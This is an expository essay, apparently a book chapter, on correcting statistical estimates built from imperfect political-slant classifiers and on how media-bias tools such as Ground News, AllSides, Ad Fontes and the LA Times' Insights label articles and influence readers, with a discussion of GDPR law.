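In the forum where 5% of posts are far-right, the program flags 14%, nearly three times the true share. In the forum where half the posts are far-right, it flags exactly half, even though one label in ten is wrong, because its misses and false alarms cancel out.

Researchers who know the error rates can work backward from the flagged share, q. It consists of correct flags and false alarms, so q = s × b + (1 − c) × (1 − b). Solving for b gives

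b = (q + c − 1) ÷ (s + c − 1)

which for the forum is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 5%.

The correction depends on accurate error rates. If researchers estimated the 90% specificity from 200 posts, its margin of error is about 4 points either way, which puts the corrected share anywhere from zero to almost 10%. A negative corrected share means that the rates don't fit the collection. The formula also becomes unreliable as s + c approaches 1, because the program then flags far-right and other posts at nearly the same rate. If the sum is 1.1, the formula multiplies any error in the flagged share by ten. Rates measured on a random split will usually be too favorable for unfamiliar outlets.

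*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) measured how far uncorrected estimates of class shares can be from the truth, using labels from Flan-UL2, an open language model, on 17 tasks. On misinformation, the model was 77.6% accurate, but its estimate of the share was off by 9 percentage points. The 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true share in 95% of repeated samples, did so in only 0.6%. On emotions, the model was 70.3% accurate, but the shares were off by only 2 points on average. The tasks have different numbers of classes, but accuracy alone doesn't determine the error in an estimated share. *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* (2023), which supplied the tasks, had suggested that 70% accuracy might be enough for some lower-stakes studies of whole populations.

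### Errors that differ between groups

Comparisons between groups can be inaccurate even when a program is accurate overall. Suppose a program finds 90% of the right-leaning articles in each of two newspapers, but wrongly labels as right-leaning 5% of the other articles in newspaper A and 15% of those in newspaper B (specificities of 95% and 85%). The error rate might be higher for B because it quotes conservative politicians more often, or because its house style resembles that of right-wing outlets in the training data.

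| Truly right-leaning | Labeled right in A | Labeled right in B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of both newspapers | 22% | 30% |
| 30% of A, 20% of B | 30.5% | 30% |

In one case the program creates an 8-point gap between identical newspapers, and in the other it hides a real 10-point gap. Its accuracy over both newspapers is about 90% each time. Correcting the shares with an average specificity of 90% would widen the false gap to 10 points, since the formula turns 22% and 30% into 15% and 25%. Researchers would need separate error rates for each newspaper.

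If the error rates were the same for both newspapers, the gap would only shrink. Outside simple cases, labeling errors can also exaggerate or reverse a result, though many researchers believe they can only weaken it, perhaps because of cases like this one. In *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) explain that even random errors can exaggerate a relationship when an analysis has several explanatory variables, and that errors related to those variables can push the result in any direction. In one of their simulations, a classifier with 74% accuracy reversed the direction of a relationship.

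They also give a real example, which concerns toxic language instead of ideology. Google's Perspective classifier matched human labels on 92% of 448,000 news comments, but it was too quick to call a comment toxic if the writer mentioned a racial or ethnic identity. Comments with more likes appeared slightly less toxic, other things being equal, when the researchers used Perspective's labels, but they could not detect this relationship with the human labels. Of 48 earlier studies they reviewed, 85% reported scores such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for classification errors.

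Ideology seems especially risky for this kind of analysis. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compared conclusions drawn from language-model labels with those drawn from human labels. The risk of a wrong conclusion was 5% for detecting humor but over 65% for ideology with some models and settings. Missed effects were more common than false ones, and neither high accuracy nor careful prompts prevented wrong conclusions. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) warns against choosing a model by accuracy alone, because errors related to party, year or incumbency may do more harm than others.

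### Repairs that use a hand-labeled sample

Researchers can correct their results by drawing a random sample from the collection they are studying and labeling it by hand. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, use the sample to measure the program's average error, then subtract it:

corrected share = program's share − average of (program's label − hand label)

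Each article is labeled 1 if it is right-leaning and 0 otherwise. At newspaper B, for example, 20% of articles are right-leaning, but the program labels 30% of 10,000 articles that way. A typical hand-labeled sample of 400 other articles has 80 right-leaning ones. The program finds 72 of them and wrongly adds 48, so it labels 120 articles right-leaning, which is 40 too many, or 10% of the sample. Subtracting those 10 percentage points from the program's 30% gives the correct share of 20%. This correction requires no assumption about which articles the program gets wrong.

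The margin of error for a 95% interval is

1.96 × √(vₑ ÷ n + vₚ ÷ N)

where n is the number of hand-labeled articles, N the number of other articles, vₑ the variance of the program's errors and vₚ the variance of its labels. For newspaper B this is 1.96 × √(0.13 ÷ 400 + 0.21 ÷ 10,000), or 3.6 points. The 400 hand labels alone would give 3.9 points. The program's 10,000 labels therefore add about as much information as 60 more hand labels.

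The method saves more hand labeling when the predictions are better. Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 hand labels with the method, and 449 without it, to show that over 20% of galaxies have spiral arms. But the method can also make an estimate less precise. In the forum where 5% of posts are far-right, the program's errors have a variance of 0.092, compared with 0.048 for the hand labels, so the corrected interval would be about 40% wider than one from the hand labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adapting to the quality of the predictions.

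Egami and colleagues' method, design-based supervised learning, is for studies that try to explain a label, such as whether articles lean further right in election years. It gives each article a corrected value,

g + (R ÷ π) × (Y − g)

where g is a prediction of the hand label, based on the language model's label and any other useful information. Y is the hand label, R is 1 for hand-labeled articles and 0 for the rest, and π is the probability that the researchers would choose the article for hand labeling. If they choose 4% at random, the error on each hand-labeled article counts 25 times, to represent the articles nobody checked. An article with a prediction of 0.7 and a hand label of 0 gets 0.7 + 25 × (0 − 0.7) = −16.8. That would be absurd as a label for the article, but averages and regressions based on such values are right in large samples, however biased the language model is. The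 researchers only have to know π and give every article some chance of selection.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, regressions on uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time. The correction method brought this close to 95%. It also worked well on the 17 real tasks with 100 hand labels, but reduced the typical error only modestly compared with using those labels alone, from 5.0 to 4.3 points for misinformation and from 4.7 to 4.5 for a news task on which the language model was 40.3% accurate. With 25 hand labels, the intervals were less reliable but still contained the true value more than 86% of the time on every task.

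TeBlunthuis and colleagues model the program's errors. Their method estimates the relationship of interest together with how the program's label depends on the correct label and on other variables, such as the outlet. For an article without a hand label, it considers every possible correct label and weights each by its probability. Unlike the method of Egami and colleagues, it also works when the political label is the explanation instead of the outcome, as in a study of whether slanted articles get more clicks. It was the only one of four methods that succeeded in all their main simulations. But the error model has to be correct. If researchers left the outlet out of it, the false gap between newspapers A and B could remain.

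These repairs all treat the hand labels as correct. If the raters know who the publisher is and its reputation influences them, the correction moves the results toward the raters' bias. The repairs also can't supply information that a small sample lacks. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* found that intervals could still be wide after correction, so researchers may miss real effects. TeBlunthuis and colleagues advise analyzing the hand labels first, because they may answer the question without a classifier. *Large Language Model Hacking* found that 100 human labels were better for avoiding false discoveries than 100,000 labels from a language model.

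### A classifier for one European newspaper

*Engagement vs. Commitment* used a left-right classifier trained on parliamentary speeches to study how slanted articles affect a newspaper's readers. The classifier's accuracy was 75.4% on 99 news articles from two unseen outlets, far lower than on data similar to the speeches. The 95% margin of error for the news articles is 1.96 × √(0.754 × 0.246 ÷ 99), or 8.5 points, which gives a range from 67% to 84%.

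Even this range may be too narrow, because it treats articles from the same outlet as independent. The researchers calculated standard errors by splitting the same 99 articles in five ways, which doesn't solve that problem. But they had adapted the classifier to the newspaper's archive, so it may do better there than on the two test outlets.

The classifier labeled 21.7% of the newspaper's 62,801 articles left and 24.2% right, for a combined 45.9%. The true share of slanted articles is uncertain because every test article leaned left or right, so the test didn't measure how often the classifier gives neutral articles a political label. If the classifier finds 88.5% of slanted articles, as it did in the test, the true share would be 46% if it mislabels 10% of neutral articles (a specificity of 90%), but 27% if it mislabels 30%.

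The researchers mainly wanted to know how readers respond. By comparing weeks when the newspaper published more or fewer right-labeled or left-labeled articles on a topic, they found that right-labeled articles increased the time readers spent on the site and left-labeled ones reduced it. This result holds only if the classifier's errors don't rise and fall with the news. If a dramatic crime led the classifier to label more neutral articles "right" and also kept people reading, the crime's effect would look like an effect of slant.

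A language model also scored the study's articles on economics, globalization and the environment, which provides a partial check on the classifier. None of these scores showed an effect on time spent on the site, so the finding that there was one depends on the classifier alone. The evidence on subscriptions is stronger, since both sets of labels indicate that right-leaning articles reduced new subscriptions around an election. The study's main findings concern hostile us-versus-them language, which the language model scored, so the classifier's accuracy doesn't affect them.

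### Comparing articles with their summaries

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* used GPT-5.2 to rate the slant of 13,777 American articles and three browsers' summaries of each. To validate the ratings, two people labeled 25 of the articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2's ratings matched one person's labels on 80% of the texts, and the two people's labels matched each other on 79%. The margin of error is about 8 points if all 100 texts are independent, but it could be up to 16 because each article and its summaries cover the same story.

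The macro F1 of 0.47 makes agreement look worse than it was. Most disagreements were between neighboring points on the five-point scale. Texts at the extremes are also so rare that disagreement on one or two could sharply lower the score for a whole class. GPT-5.2 rated only 15 of the 13,777 articles far left.

The conclusion that summaries reduce bias requires GPT-5.2's ratings to be accurate on average and its errors to be similar on articles and summaries. The researchers report its accuracy only for articles and summaries combined, which doesn't show whether the errors are similar.

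Random errors alone can't explain the result. About 1,650 slanted articles per browser received less slanted summaries, while only about 440 center articles received slanted ones. If summaries kept the slant of their articles and GPT-5.2 erred at random, the two numbers would be about equal. Random errors may still inflate the reported 30.8% rate at which slanted articles received less slanted summaries. If all 440 moves away from the center were errors, a similar number of moves toward it could be errors too, and excluding those would lower the rate to about 22%.

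Errors that depend on the format are harder to rule out. GPT-5.2 rated 39% of the articles as slanted, compared with an average of 32% of the summaries. If it missed more of the slant in short, plain texts, it could produce this difference even when the summaries were as slanted as the articles. If the validation sample resembled the whole collection, it had about ten slanted articles and two dozen slanted summaries, too few to detect whether GPT-5.2 missed slant more often in the summaries.

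Shortness alone doesn't seem to make GPT-5.2 label summaries "center", because the results differ between browsers. It rated 37% of the summaries from Perplexity's Comet browser as slanted, almost the same share as for the articles, but 25% of those from Microsoft Edge. The finding that Edge's summaries are more neutral than Comet's is therefore better supported than the average difference between articles and summaries.

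### What a confidence score means

Many programs attach a confidence score to each label. The scores are calibrated if about 80% of the labels with 80% confidence match the reference label, and likewise at every other level. To check this, researchers group predictions by confidence and count the matches in each group. They need many hand labels, since even a group of 100 predictions at 90% confidence has a margin of error of about 6 points.

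The classifier in *Engagement vs. Commitment* had an average confidence of 91.8% on the newspaper's articles and an accuracy of 75.4% on articles from the two unseen outlets. The 16-point gap doesn't measure overconfidence, because the two figures come from different articles, but it is a reason not to assume that 91.8% of the newspaper's labels are right.

Scores that are calibrated on one collection can be badly wrong on another. Suppose half the posts in a test set are far-right, and 90% of the posts that score 90% are far-right, which is odds of 9 to 1. In the forum where 5% of posts are far-right, the starting odds are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 19, or a 32% chance. Calibration can also hide differences between groups. Suppose 20% of the articles in each of newspapers A and B are right-leaning, and the program gives every label 90% confidence.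 It would be calibrated overall, but its accuracy would be 94% on A and 86% on B.

When someone asks a language model how confident it is, the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer. Nothing guarantees that labels with "90%" confidence are right nine times in ten. The number can still help to sort labels if higher ratings go with fewer errors, as it did when Lee and colleagues inferred people's political party.

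Calibrated probabilities are also useful for estimating totals. If 1,000 articles each have a 30% chance of being right-leaning, a program that assigns each article its more likely label will classify none of them as right-leaning. Adding up the probabilities gives the correct estimate of 300.

Even a perfectly calibrated confidence score measures only how likely a prediction is to match the reference label. If the reference labels are outlet ratings, 97% confidence on a guest column means a 97% chance that the prediction matches the outlet's rating, not that it describes the column's own position.

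## What media-bias tools tell readers, and how readers respond

Readers of a media-bias tool usually see a word such as "center-left", a colored graph or a point on a chart. They can conclude more from this label if the tool also shows what it describes, who or what assigned it and when, and how often such labels are wrong.

### What the tools display

Ground News collects articles from more than forty thousand outlets and uses AI to publish about thirty thousand summaries of news events a day, according to CJR's *The Business of Balance* (2025). On September 3, 2025, its top headline was about Florida ending vaccine mandates for schools. A blue, white and red graph called a "bias distribution" appeared beside the headline. Of the 69 articles behind the story, 55% came from center outlets such as CNBC, 37% from left-leaning ones such as the Associated Press, and 5% from right-leaning ones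 such as the New York Post.

Those percentages describe the outlets. A reader who takes the 37% as the share of left-leaning coverage assumes that each article has the same politics as its outlet. The percentages work better for finding "blindspots", stories that one side mostly ignores, because that depends only on which outlets covered a story.

Ground News gets its outlet labels from AllSides, Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check. AllSides told CJR that Ground News uses its ratings without formal permission, Media Bias/Fact Check said it has no agreement with the site, and Ad Fontes said the site pays. The raters often disagree, and Ground News hides this by combining their ratings into a single label. AllSides and Media Bias/Fact Check, for example, gave the same label to only 57% of the domains they both rate. Ground News also has a factuality rating for each outlet but shows it only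 to paying users, so most visitors see an outlet's political leaning but not its reliability.

Ad Fontes shows each outlet as a point on its chart, with political bias on the horizontal axis and reliability on the vertical one. Otero and colleagues explain that the point is a weighted average of the outlet's articles, in which unreliable and strongly biased articles count for more, by a formula that the company keeps secret. If nine articles score 0 for bias and one unreliable article scores 30, the plain average is 3, but if the unreliable article counts three times, the outlet's score is 90 ÷ 12 = 7.5. A reader can't tell from the point whether the outlet leans slightly all the time or occasionally publishes an extreme piece, though the interactive version of the chart gives more detail.

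The horizontal scale is also hard to interpret exactly. Otero and colleagues describe nine categories of 12 units each, or 108 units in total, but the scale runs from −42 to +42, which is only 84. Since March 2025, Ad Fontes has also rated more than 140 foreign outlets on the political spectrum of their own country, so a German outlet and an American one with the same score may support quite different policies.

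Ad Fontes's human panels still rate the most important stories of the day, but an AI model trained on their work now rates the "long tail" of other articles, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *Ad Fontes Media Now Offers AI-Driven Bias and Reliability Ratings*. The company's founder suggests in *Ad Fontes Media Debuts AI Technology to Rate News Sources* that social media companies could show the ratings beside articles in their feeds. A reader who saw such a score would need to know whether three analysts or a program produced it.

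AllSides' pages about individual outlets disclose more. Each page names the method behind the rating and gives a dated confidence level. Unless otherwise noted, the rating covers only online news, not television, print or radio. The confidence level is based on how many reviews AllSides has done and how consistent they are, so it isn't a probability. AllSides rates itself "Mixed", its label for sites that collect articles from all sides, and has high confidence in that rating. AllSides explains that at least two reviews have affirmed the rating "or the source is transparent about bias". The "Mixed" label is useful because it distinguishes a collection of partisan articles from an outlet whose own articles are centrist.

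### A label for any article on request

AllSides also offers the Bias Checker, which labels single articles. The company launched it in August 2024, using GPT-4o (AllSides, 2024). A user pastes in a link and within seconds receives an estimated rating, an analysis and examples of possibly biased text.

AllSides' *Using Artificial Intelligence for Civil Discourse*, a lesson plan for schools, says the tool's makers have "carefully calibrated" it to reflect the average judgment of all Americans. "Calibrated" here seems to mean adjusted, not that the tool's confidence matches its accuracy. An average can also hide disagreement. If half of readers rated an article −3 and the other half rated it +3, it would come out as "center".

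AllSides could test its claim by including some articles in its blind surveys and reporting how far the Bias Checker's ratings were from the survey averages. Its announcements include no such figure and don't specify whether GPT-4o receives the outlet's name, which a link usually reveals. This matters because naming the source is enough to change GPT-4o's label for the same headline.

The lesson plan asks students to note one way the tool lives up to the claim and one way it doesn't. AllSides published the reply of an 11th-grade student who had checked articles from Tangle, a newsletter that presents arguments from both sides, and 1440, which sticks to facts. The student thought most of the overall ratings were about right but found the examples of bias less convincing. The tool flagged statements that Tangle had quoted to show what partisans were saying. It also flagged a grocery advertisement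 in 1440 and a list of items recovered after an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump.

AllSides warns users on screen that the examples "may not always represent legitimate bias concerns", and reports that it has since upgraded the tool to address the student's criticisms. One student's test can't provide an error rate, but it shows why examples are worth displaying. They let the student see that the tool had mistaken an advertisement for biased reporting, which a "center" rating alone would have hidden.

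In March 2025 the Los Angeles Times launched Insights, which labels the paper's own opinion pieces. The table compares it with the other tools.

| Tool | What the label describes | Who or what makes it | Date | Sign of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides outlet page | An outlet's online news | Panels, surveys or single reviewers | Shown with the confidence level | Confidence level |
| AllSides Bias Checker | One article | GPT-4o | Made on request | The word "estimated" and a general warning |
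| Ground News | An outlet | Three rating companies | Not mentioned by CJR | Not mentioned by CJR |
| Ad Fontes chart | An outlet or program | Panels of analysts, with secret weighting | Can change daily | More detail in the interactive version |
| Insights | One opinion piece | An outside company's AI | Not mentioned at launch | A notice that AI is experimental |

Neither AllSides' announcements of the Bias Checker nor *L.A. Times Insights*, the Los Angeles Times' page about its tool, gives an error rate.

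### The Los Angeles Times labels its own columnists

Patrick Soon-Shiong, the paper's owner, announced Insights on March 3, 2025, in *A letter to readers* (Soon-Shiong, 2025). He also introduced a "Voices" tag for columns, reviews and anything else written from a point of view. Insights would appear on some of these pieces but not on news reports. It would estimate where a piece's views "may fall on the political spectrum", summarize them and offer different views. Soon-Shiong told readers that the editorial staff had no part in the analysis and invited them to report errors.

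The LA Times scale has five labels: left, center left, center, center right and right. The newspaper produced them with Particle, a news startup, and used Perplexity, an AI search company, to identify the ideas in each piece, according to TheWrap's *LA Times Pulls AI Tool One Day After Launch for Downplaying KKK*. No editor or journalist checked the output before publication.

Within a day, Insights caused a problem with a column by Gustavo Arellano. The column marked 100 years since Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles, removed Ku Klux Klan members from its council. Under the heading "different views on the topic", Insights added that local histories sometimes present the Klan of the 1920s as a response to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". It also added that critics thought focusing on the Klan distracted from the diverse city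 Anaheim is today. A New York Times reporter drew attention to the additions, and within hours the Los Angeles Times removed Insights from the column but left it on other opinion pieces.

Whether the text defended the Klan is open to dispute. The words "minimizing its ideological threat" can be read as criticizing the local histories, and Arellano pointed out that news reports had quoted only part of what the AI added. Futurism reports that he didn't think the claims were exactly wrong. Hector Becerra, the managing editor, told colleagues that people had misread a badly written sentence.

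The objection was to the generated counterarguments, not to the column's political label, so the removal is not evidence that the labels were inaccurate. Even a perfect left-right classifier would have left the offending sentences in place. But nobody at the paper read the labels or the counterarguments before publication, which was a weakness of both.

Later reports are confusing because they concern two features, Insights and a "bias meter". TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter* quotes Becerra saying in April 2025 that people had mostly moved on from the "bias meter", by which he meant a visual gauge like those on AllSides that Soon-Shiong had wanted but the paper never launched. TheWrap later updated its story to clarify the distinction. At the time, the paper was still using Insights on opinion pieces to place each one on a left-right scale.

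In July 2026 the Los Angeles Times' page about Insights still described the tool in the present tense. The wording suggests that the paper hasn't formally ended the tool, but doesn't prove that new columns still receive labels.

A column by Matt K. Lewis is a better test of the labels than the Klan column. Lewis argued that cruelty was a central feature of Trump's second administration, and Insights labeled the column "center-left", according to NewsLab. But Click2Houston's *Don't like a columnist's opinion?* (2025) reports that Lewis describes himself as a Reagan Republican and believed the paper had hired him as part of Soon-Shiong's effort to add conservative and moderate voices.

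The label may be defensible for the column, since opposition to Trump's deportations and budget cuts is more common on the left. But it would be misleading as a description of Lewis, and readers who see "center-left" next to a writer's name can easily take it that way. The label could also mislead the paper. If Soon-Shiong used Insights to count the opinion section's conservative pieces, he would count a conservative's criticism of Trump as left-leaning.

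### An experiment with 124 readers

*The explanation makes sense* tested how labels of this kind influence people. In August 2024, 124 American crowd workers each received three short news snippets about the same story, one each from a left, center and right outlet, without the outlets' names. For each snippet, they chose left, center or right and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Then they reread it with GPT-4o's label and explanation and answered again. Half saw one-sentence explanations and half saw three bullet points.

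This produced 372 pairs of judgments. The reference was again the outlets' AllSides labels, which GPT-4o's own labels matched about half of the time.

| | Judgments | Matched the reference before seeing the AI's label | Matched it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's label matched the reference | 184 | 125 (68%) | 140 (76%) |
| AI's label did not match | 188 | 48 (26%) | 33 (18%) |
| All | 372 | 173 (47%) | 173 (47%) |

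With GPT-4o's help, participants matched the reference in 15 more cases when its label was a match and in 15 fewer when it wasn't, so the total stayed at 173. Their average confidence rating nevertheless rose from 5.29 to 5.75, and the increase was almost the same whether GPT-4o's label matched the reference (0.46) or not (0.45).

Rereading might account for some of the extra confidence. Everyone read each snippet twice, and no group reread without the AI, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rereading from that of the AI. The switches are better evidence of the AI's influence. Participants initially disagreed with GPT-4o in 144 cases. They switched to its label in 42 of these, and to the third label, which neither they nor GPT-4o had chosen, in only 6. Rereading alone probably wouldn't produce such a lopsided result.

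Participants also agreed with each other more after seeing the AI's labels, though agreement remained low (Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.28). A company that surveyed readers after showing them its labels could mistake such agreement for evidence that the labels are accurate, when it partly reflects the labels' influence.

Longer explanations were more persuasive. People changed 37 of 186 answers (20%) after three bullet points and 14 of 186 (8%) after a single sentence, so the odds of a change were about three times as high with the longer explanation. After adjusting for differences between participants, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 3.2. The estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.5 to 7.1) because people changed only 51 answers in all.

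People who saw the bullet points also started out less confident, which may have made them readier to switch, though the researchers adjusted for this. Excluding the 8 snippets that GPT-4o had labeled differently with each kind of explanation lowered the ratio only to 2.9. Confidence didn't rise significantly more with one kind of explanation than with the other.

The written comments suggest why some people deferred. One participant thought the AI could take "an unbiased view" that was difficult for someone with strong feelings about Trump. Another complained that it considered which policy an article discussed, not how the article discussed it. In about half of the comments, people described the article and gave no opinion of the AI.

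These results may not apply fully to a news app. The participants were paid to label short snippets, whereas readers of a whole article can find more evidence against a label. Only 21 of the 124 participants were Republicans. Every participant saw a reason with the label, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to a label like "center-left" without one. Switching away from the outlet's label isn't always a mistake, since trained readers sometimes disagree with that label too.

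### Labels and the choice of what to read

Political labels could also influence which articles people open and whether they trust them. In *There's another reason the L.A. Times' AI-generated opinion ratings are bad*, Joshua Benton (2025) of the journalism site Nieman Lab argued that the Insights labels make opinion pieces less persuasive because it becomes harder for readers to change their minds. A conservative who finds a column convincing and then sees "left" above it would have to accept agreeing with the other side.

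The best evidence that labels affect which stories people choose comes from an experiment with outlet names. In *Red Media, Blue Media* (2009), Iyengar and Hahn randomly attributed the same news stories to different organizations. Republicans preferred stories attributed to Fox News and avoided those attributed to CNN or NPR, while Democrats avoided Fox. The pattern held even for stories about travel and crime. If "left" and "right" labels affect readers in the same way, a tool meant to broaden people's reading could help them avoid the other side. But an outlet's name also brings to mind its reputation for quality, so an AI label may have a weaker effect.

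A political label may have little effect on readers. In *How do we raise media bias awareness effectively?*, Spinde, Jeggle and colleagues (2022) showed 985 people a biased liberal or conservative article, accompanied by a general warning about media bias, marks on the biased passages, a political classification of the article, a combination of these, or none. The warning and the marked passages made people more aware of bias, but the political classification had no detectable effect. None of the three changed people's attitudes. These results give tool designers a reason to show readers the evidence in the text as well as the label.

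Reliability labels have also had modest effects in everyday use. Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment in which a browser extension showed credibility ratings beside news links in people's search results and social media feeds. Over three weeks, they detected no average change in how much people read from unreliable sources, though the heaviest readers of such sources may have shifted toward more reliable ones. Political labels could work differently because readers often want news from a particular side.

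CJR reports that the political scientist Curtis Bram surveyed more than 1,200 Ground News subscribers before and after they read four stories from its "blindspot" feed. Three of the stories didn't change their views. The fourth reported limits on Cuban refugees under President Biden, and Republicans who read it became more favorable to admitting refugees. Bram concluded that highlighting such stories can reduce polarization in some contexts.

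That is encouraging, but readers got the new information from the story itself, which the labels helped the site find. The subscribers had also chosen a service that promises every side of the news, so other readers might skip the story. Kathleen Hall Jamieson, the founder of FactCheck.org, told CJR that people who ask for unbiased news often mean news that agrees with their own biases. Those people could use the labels to avoid anything from the other side.

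### The case for showing labels

In their defense, the companies mainly argue that bias does most harm when readers don't notice it. AllSides argues that bias is dangerous only when someone hides it and presents it as unbiased truth. Even a label that is only roughly right can prompt a reader to compare two accounts of the same event. Someone who sees that 55% of a story's coverage came from center outlets and 5% from right-leaning ones may look up the New York Post's version, which might otherwise never have appeared in their feed.

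Human ratings are subjective too, as AllSides acknowledges about its own, and ordinary readers in the GPT-4o experiment agreed very little with each other. Without AI, labels would therefore still be subjective, and most articles would have only their outlet's label or none, because people can't read enough of them. Since 2019, Ad Fontes' analysts have rated as many articles and episodes as the number of news events Ground News summarizes in a little over three days.

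This defense works better for a tool readers consult than for a label a publisher attaches. Someone who pastes a link into the Bias Checker has asked for a second opinion and can ignore it. AllSides also recommends the tool to journalists for finding unintended bias, and a reporter can dismiss a flag on a quotation before anyone else sees it. The Los Angeles Times put its analysis on the same page as the column, where readers may assume the paper endorses the analysis.

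Bias labels can also distract readers from the quality of the journalism. Kelly McBride, a media ethics specialist at Poynter, said in a Poynter article (2021) that readers should also consider the quality of the reporting, writing and editing. She thought it made little sense to rate local news for bias, because local outlets serve communities with different politics. Ad Fontes partly addresses her first point with its second axis. Ground News makes the concern more serious by putting its factuality ratings behind a paywall, because readers who see only political labels may treat an accurate report and a false one as two sides of a story.

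### When the label is wrong about a person or an outlet

The people and organizations being labeled have more at stake than the readers. Deseret News reports that Mariel Garza, a former editorials editor of the Los Angeles Times, said writers might object to being categorized "in simple and not necessarily helpful terms". The paper's union supported separating news from opinion more clearly, but doubted that AI analysis without editorial checks would increase trust in the media, according to The Decoder's *LA Times AI tool lasts just one day before generating sympathetic view*.

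Ad Fontes suggests that publishers use its AI ratings to show advertisers the quality of their work, so an outlet with an unfairly low score could lose business. Articles outside the day's top stories are more likely to have only an AI rating from Ad Fontes. Small and specialized outlets probably publish many such articles and may have few staff to challenge a mistake.

The European Union's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), protects people but not companies, so it treats a political label on a person very differently from one on a news outlet. Article 9 prohibits processing personal data that reveal political opinions unless an exception applies. Exceptions include explicit consent and information that the person has "manifestly made public".

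In Case C-184/20 (2022), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Article 9 of the GDPR also covers information that reveals sensitive traits indirectly. The case concerned a Lithuanian law under which officials published declarations of interests online, including the names of spouses and partners. The Court held that these names fall under Article 9 because they can reveal a person's sexual orientation. Article 9 also lists political opinions, so the same reasoning should apply to a program that infers someone's politics from posts about religion or sports.

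In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court stated that the prohibition in Article 9 applies whether or not the information revealed is correct. A company therefore couldn't escape it by showing that its classifier is wrong about 40% of people.

Another case from 2023, C-300/21, involved Austria's postal company, which had used an algorithm to estimate people's affinity with political parties from social and demographic data. The algorithm assigned one man a strong affinity with a party he didn't want to be associated with. He had not consented, and he sued for €1,000, although the company hadn't passed the label on to anyone. The Court decided that a breach of the GDPR entitles a person to compensation only if they have suffered actual damage, but that the damage doesn't have to reach any particular level of seriousness.

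Classifying a newspaper column is much easier to justify legally than classifying a private person's posts. Columnists publish their political arguments deliberately, and the GDPR requires member states to make exemptions for journalism where these are needed to protect free expression. Someone who posts publicly about the Bible on Reddit has arguably not made a party preference public. Researchers can rely on a separate exception if they have a basis in law and suitable safeguards.

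Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that use biometric data, such as images of faces, to sort individuals by their inferred political opinions. The ban doesn't apply to inferences from what people write, which remain subject to the GDPR.

### What a label would have to disclose

To read a label as an estimate, people need to know what it describes, which standard it follows and how often it fails on similar items. For Lewis's column, Insights could have displayed a notice like this one, in which the figures and the test are invented:

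*Center-left (estimate). This label describes the column, not its author. An AI model assigned it in April 2025 from the text alone, without the names of the writer or the newspaper. In a test on 400 opinion columns, the model's label matched that of a politically balanced panel 70% of the time. Of the 80 columns it called center-left, the panel called 12 center-right or right. Main reason for the label: criticism of the Trump administration. Report an error.*

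The first sentences would prevent the most likely misunderstanding, that Insights had labeled Lewis a liberal. The date matters because a developer's update can change a model's labels, and the political meaning of an argument can change too. The statement about names lets readers know that the label isn't based simply on the newspaper's reputation. For an outlet label, such as those on Ground News, the notice should instead state that nobody assessed the article.

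The error rate must come from items like the one on the page. A rate for all news articles would be of little use for opinion columns, and a rate for obviously partisan columns would understate the risk of error for Lewis's. The 12 errors out of 80 are more useful here than the overall 70%, because they show how often a column labeled "center-left" is one that a panel would put on the right. If the tool can't perform reasonably well on such columns, it should be able to give no label.

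*The explanation makes sense* also suggests that a tool could link each reason to a quotation from the article, show how human raters divided, or give the best case for each of the three labels. It also proposes showing a confidence score and marking anything below 0.65 as borderline. That threshold is arbitrary and would mean little unless the developers had checked the scores against hand labels. A precise number could also make a weak label look more scientific.

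The researchers haven't tested these suggestions. In their experiment, longer explanations made people more likely to adopt the AI's label, so a long notice might do the same. A new experiment could show two groups the same labels, some of them deliberately wrong, and add the notice for only one of them. A third group would reread the articles without labels. If the notice worked, people who saw it would reject more of the wrong labels without rejecting more of the right ones.
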